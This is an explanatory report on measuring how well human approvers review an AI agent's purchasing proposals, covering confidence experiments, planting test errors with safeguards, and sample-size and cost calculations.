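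| Managers and type of help | Own estimate of success | Own confidence (1–7) | Experts' quality rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All managers, chatbot | +1.7 points* | +0.21 | +0.26 |
| All managers, agentic system | +3.3 points | +0.23 | −0.03* |
| Managers with a PhD, agentic system | +8.4 points | −0.06* | +0.16* |
| Managers with 10 or more years' experience, agentic system | +4.0 points* | +0.39 | +0.42 |

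Managers became more optimistic and confident with the agentic system, but on average the experts saw no improvement in the managers' plans. The chatbot raised both the managers' confidence and the quality of their plans.

Managers with a PhD who used the agentic system became much more optimistic about success, but quality did not reliably improve. Their score on the separate confidence scale did not rise. Of these managers, 64% sent the system only one message, compared with 34% of PhD holders who used the chatbot. They may have accepted the system's first answer without testing it, but the experiment can't confirm that.

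Experienced managers wrote better plans with the agentic system. The paper's abstract describes this as improvement "without confidence inflation", but their confidence rose more than the average for all managers. Some of that rise may have been justified, because their plans had improved.

The subgroups had only 113 and 184 people across all three conditions, so their results are tentative. The task was also imaginary, and the agentic system had only three of its ten planned components.

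Even managers who revised their plans alone raised their estimate of success by about 5 points. Okafor may similarly feel surer of a contract after a second look without having learned anything new, so the company can't use his confidence to measure the quality of his review.

### Planting errors in proposals

To calculate a wrongful approval rate, the company has to know which proposals are defective. It can thoroughly recheck a sample of proposals or plant flaws itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends planting flaws to test how AI developers supervise their own agents. It proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It compares this to medical testing, which uses samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

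Hsu and colleagues recommend a similar test for banks. The bank would occasionally give approvers a proposal with an important mistake and stop the action before it could do harm.

The company could choose which errors to plant by kind, starting, for packaging contracts, with the four questions an approver has to answer. Litvak listed 62 categories of error before planting any in psychology papers. Litvak found that basic mistakes were too easy for the AI reviewers, and that making good ones often required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes.

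| Question | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Are the facts right? | The price leaves out delivery. |
| Does the evidence support the conclusion? | The file omits a former customer's complaint about late deliveries. |
| Is the proposal within the agent's authority? | A renewal clause adds a third year. |
| Is it a good decision? | The contract assumes steady demand, but the production plan ends the product next year. |

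Someone who knows the business should confirm that each error matters. In the emergency-department study, an audit found six items missing from the AI drafts, but physicians writing the notes themselves had left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases. If good approvers would accept a contract without the deleted fact, missing the deletion is weak evidence that they review poorly.

The company should record both whether the approver refused the proposal and whether they found the error. If Okafor refuses the contract because he dislikes the supplier, the company is safe, but he has not caught the missing delivery charge. If he approves it, the company can find out in a short conversation whether he never looked for the charge or saw it and misunderstood it, two problems that need different remedies.

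**The software should block the commitment before it takes effect.** It should mark the proposal as a test with a label Okafor can't see, and refuse to sign or send anything if he approves. It should also keep the invented figures out of the purchasing records so that the agent doesn't use them later. Someone should tell Okafor about the test right after he decides, so that he doesn't call a supplier about an invented quotation. It makes sense to try the block on a trivial order first.

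To measure how often an approver wrongly rejects proposals, the company can include ordinary ones that two other people have checked in full and judged sound, without telling the approver which ones they are. Planted errors alone can't reveal these rejections.

Approvers should know that the company tests them by planting errors in some proposals, why it does so and how it will use the results, but not which proposals are tests. Secret tests could make people feel that the company is trying to catch them out. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using such measures to punish people.

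People who know about the tests may check more carefully than usual. Planting errors also makes defects more common, and people catch a larger share of targets when targets are more common. The measured catch rate may therefore be higher than the rate in normal work. Keeping the tests infrequent would help, since adding 10 defective proposals to 1,000, of which 50 are already defective, raises the defective share only from 5% to about 6%.

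A test result also goes out of date. In the system Hsu and colleagues propose, a new model or a weakened control can cancel an agent's profile, and their example profiles last a month at most. The packaging company should also repeat its test after a major change to the agent or the approval screen. Hsu and colleagues' paper is a working draft, and they leave open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

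### Turning rates into numbers of proposals

Once a company has both error rates, it can estimate how many errors to expect in a year. The following calculation illustrates this by applying the rates from Hossain and colleagues' experiment with four approval screens to 1,000 hypothetical proposals, of which 5% are defective.

| Screen | Defective proposals approved, out of 50 | Sound proposals refused, out of 950 |
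|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | about 28 | about 79 |
| Consent Ledger | about 12 | about 135 |

Before rounding, using the Ledger would stop about 15.4 more defective proposals and 55.4 more sound ones. Leaving aside the time spent on reviews, that is worthwhile if refusing a sound proposal costs less than about 28% of the loss from approving a defective one (15.4 ÷ 55.4). In the earlier packaging example, the invented costs were $2,000 and $60,000, a ratio of about 3%, so the Ledger would easily be worthwhile.

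Decisions also took about 17 seconds longer with the Ledger, or less than five hours over 1,000 proposals. Real contracts would take far longer to review with either screen.

The calculation also shows why the refusal rate is a poor guide. It would rise from about 10% with the short description to about 17% with the Ledger, but only about 22% of the refused proposals would be defective in both cases. A manager who saw only the refusals could not tell that the Ledger had stopped 15 bad contracts.

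Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe. Professionals who rarely see a defect might miss a larger share of defects but reject fewer sound proposals, so neither column is a safe estimate of the error rates to plan for.

### How many decisions a comparison needs

Suppose the company wants to know whether the Ledger is really better than a plain log of the same facts. In the experiment, the wrongful approval rates were about 24% and 33% (24.2% and 32.5% before rounding to whole numbers). A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed in each group:

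n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't.

n = 7.85 × (0.183 + 0.219) ÷ 0.083² ≈ 460

This is also an illustration, because the true rates are unknown. The 460 decisions must all concern defective proposals, since a wrongful approval rate is calculated only from those. Hossain and colleagues had 120 such decisions per screen. If 5% of real proposals were defective, a company that didn't plant errors would need about 9,200 proposals for each screen, and would have to identify all the defective ones.

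The formula also assumes independent decisions, but each person in Hossain and colleagues' experiment judged six unsafe requests. If the correlation between one person's decisions were 0.1, the company would need about 50% more decisions in each group, or roughly 690 from 115 people. Few purchasing departments have that many approvers, so comparisons between screens are better suited to researchers or to several companies working together.

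A small test can still show whether a review is worth keeping. If the department's approvers caught 9 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 45%, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 68%. That interval is too wide to compare two screens. But with the invented costs used earlier, reviewing the packaging contract was worthwhile at any catch rate above about 11%. The whole interval is above that, so the result would justify keeping the review.

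Ten planted errors per approver would be too few to justify ranking the approvers. If two people each had a true catch rate of 45%, the number of errors they caught would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time by chance.
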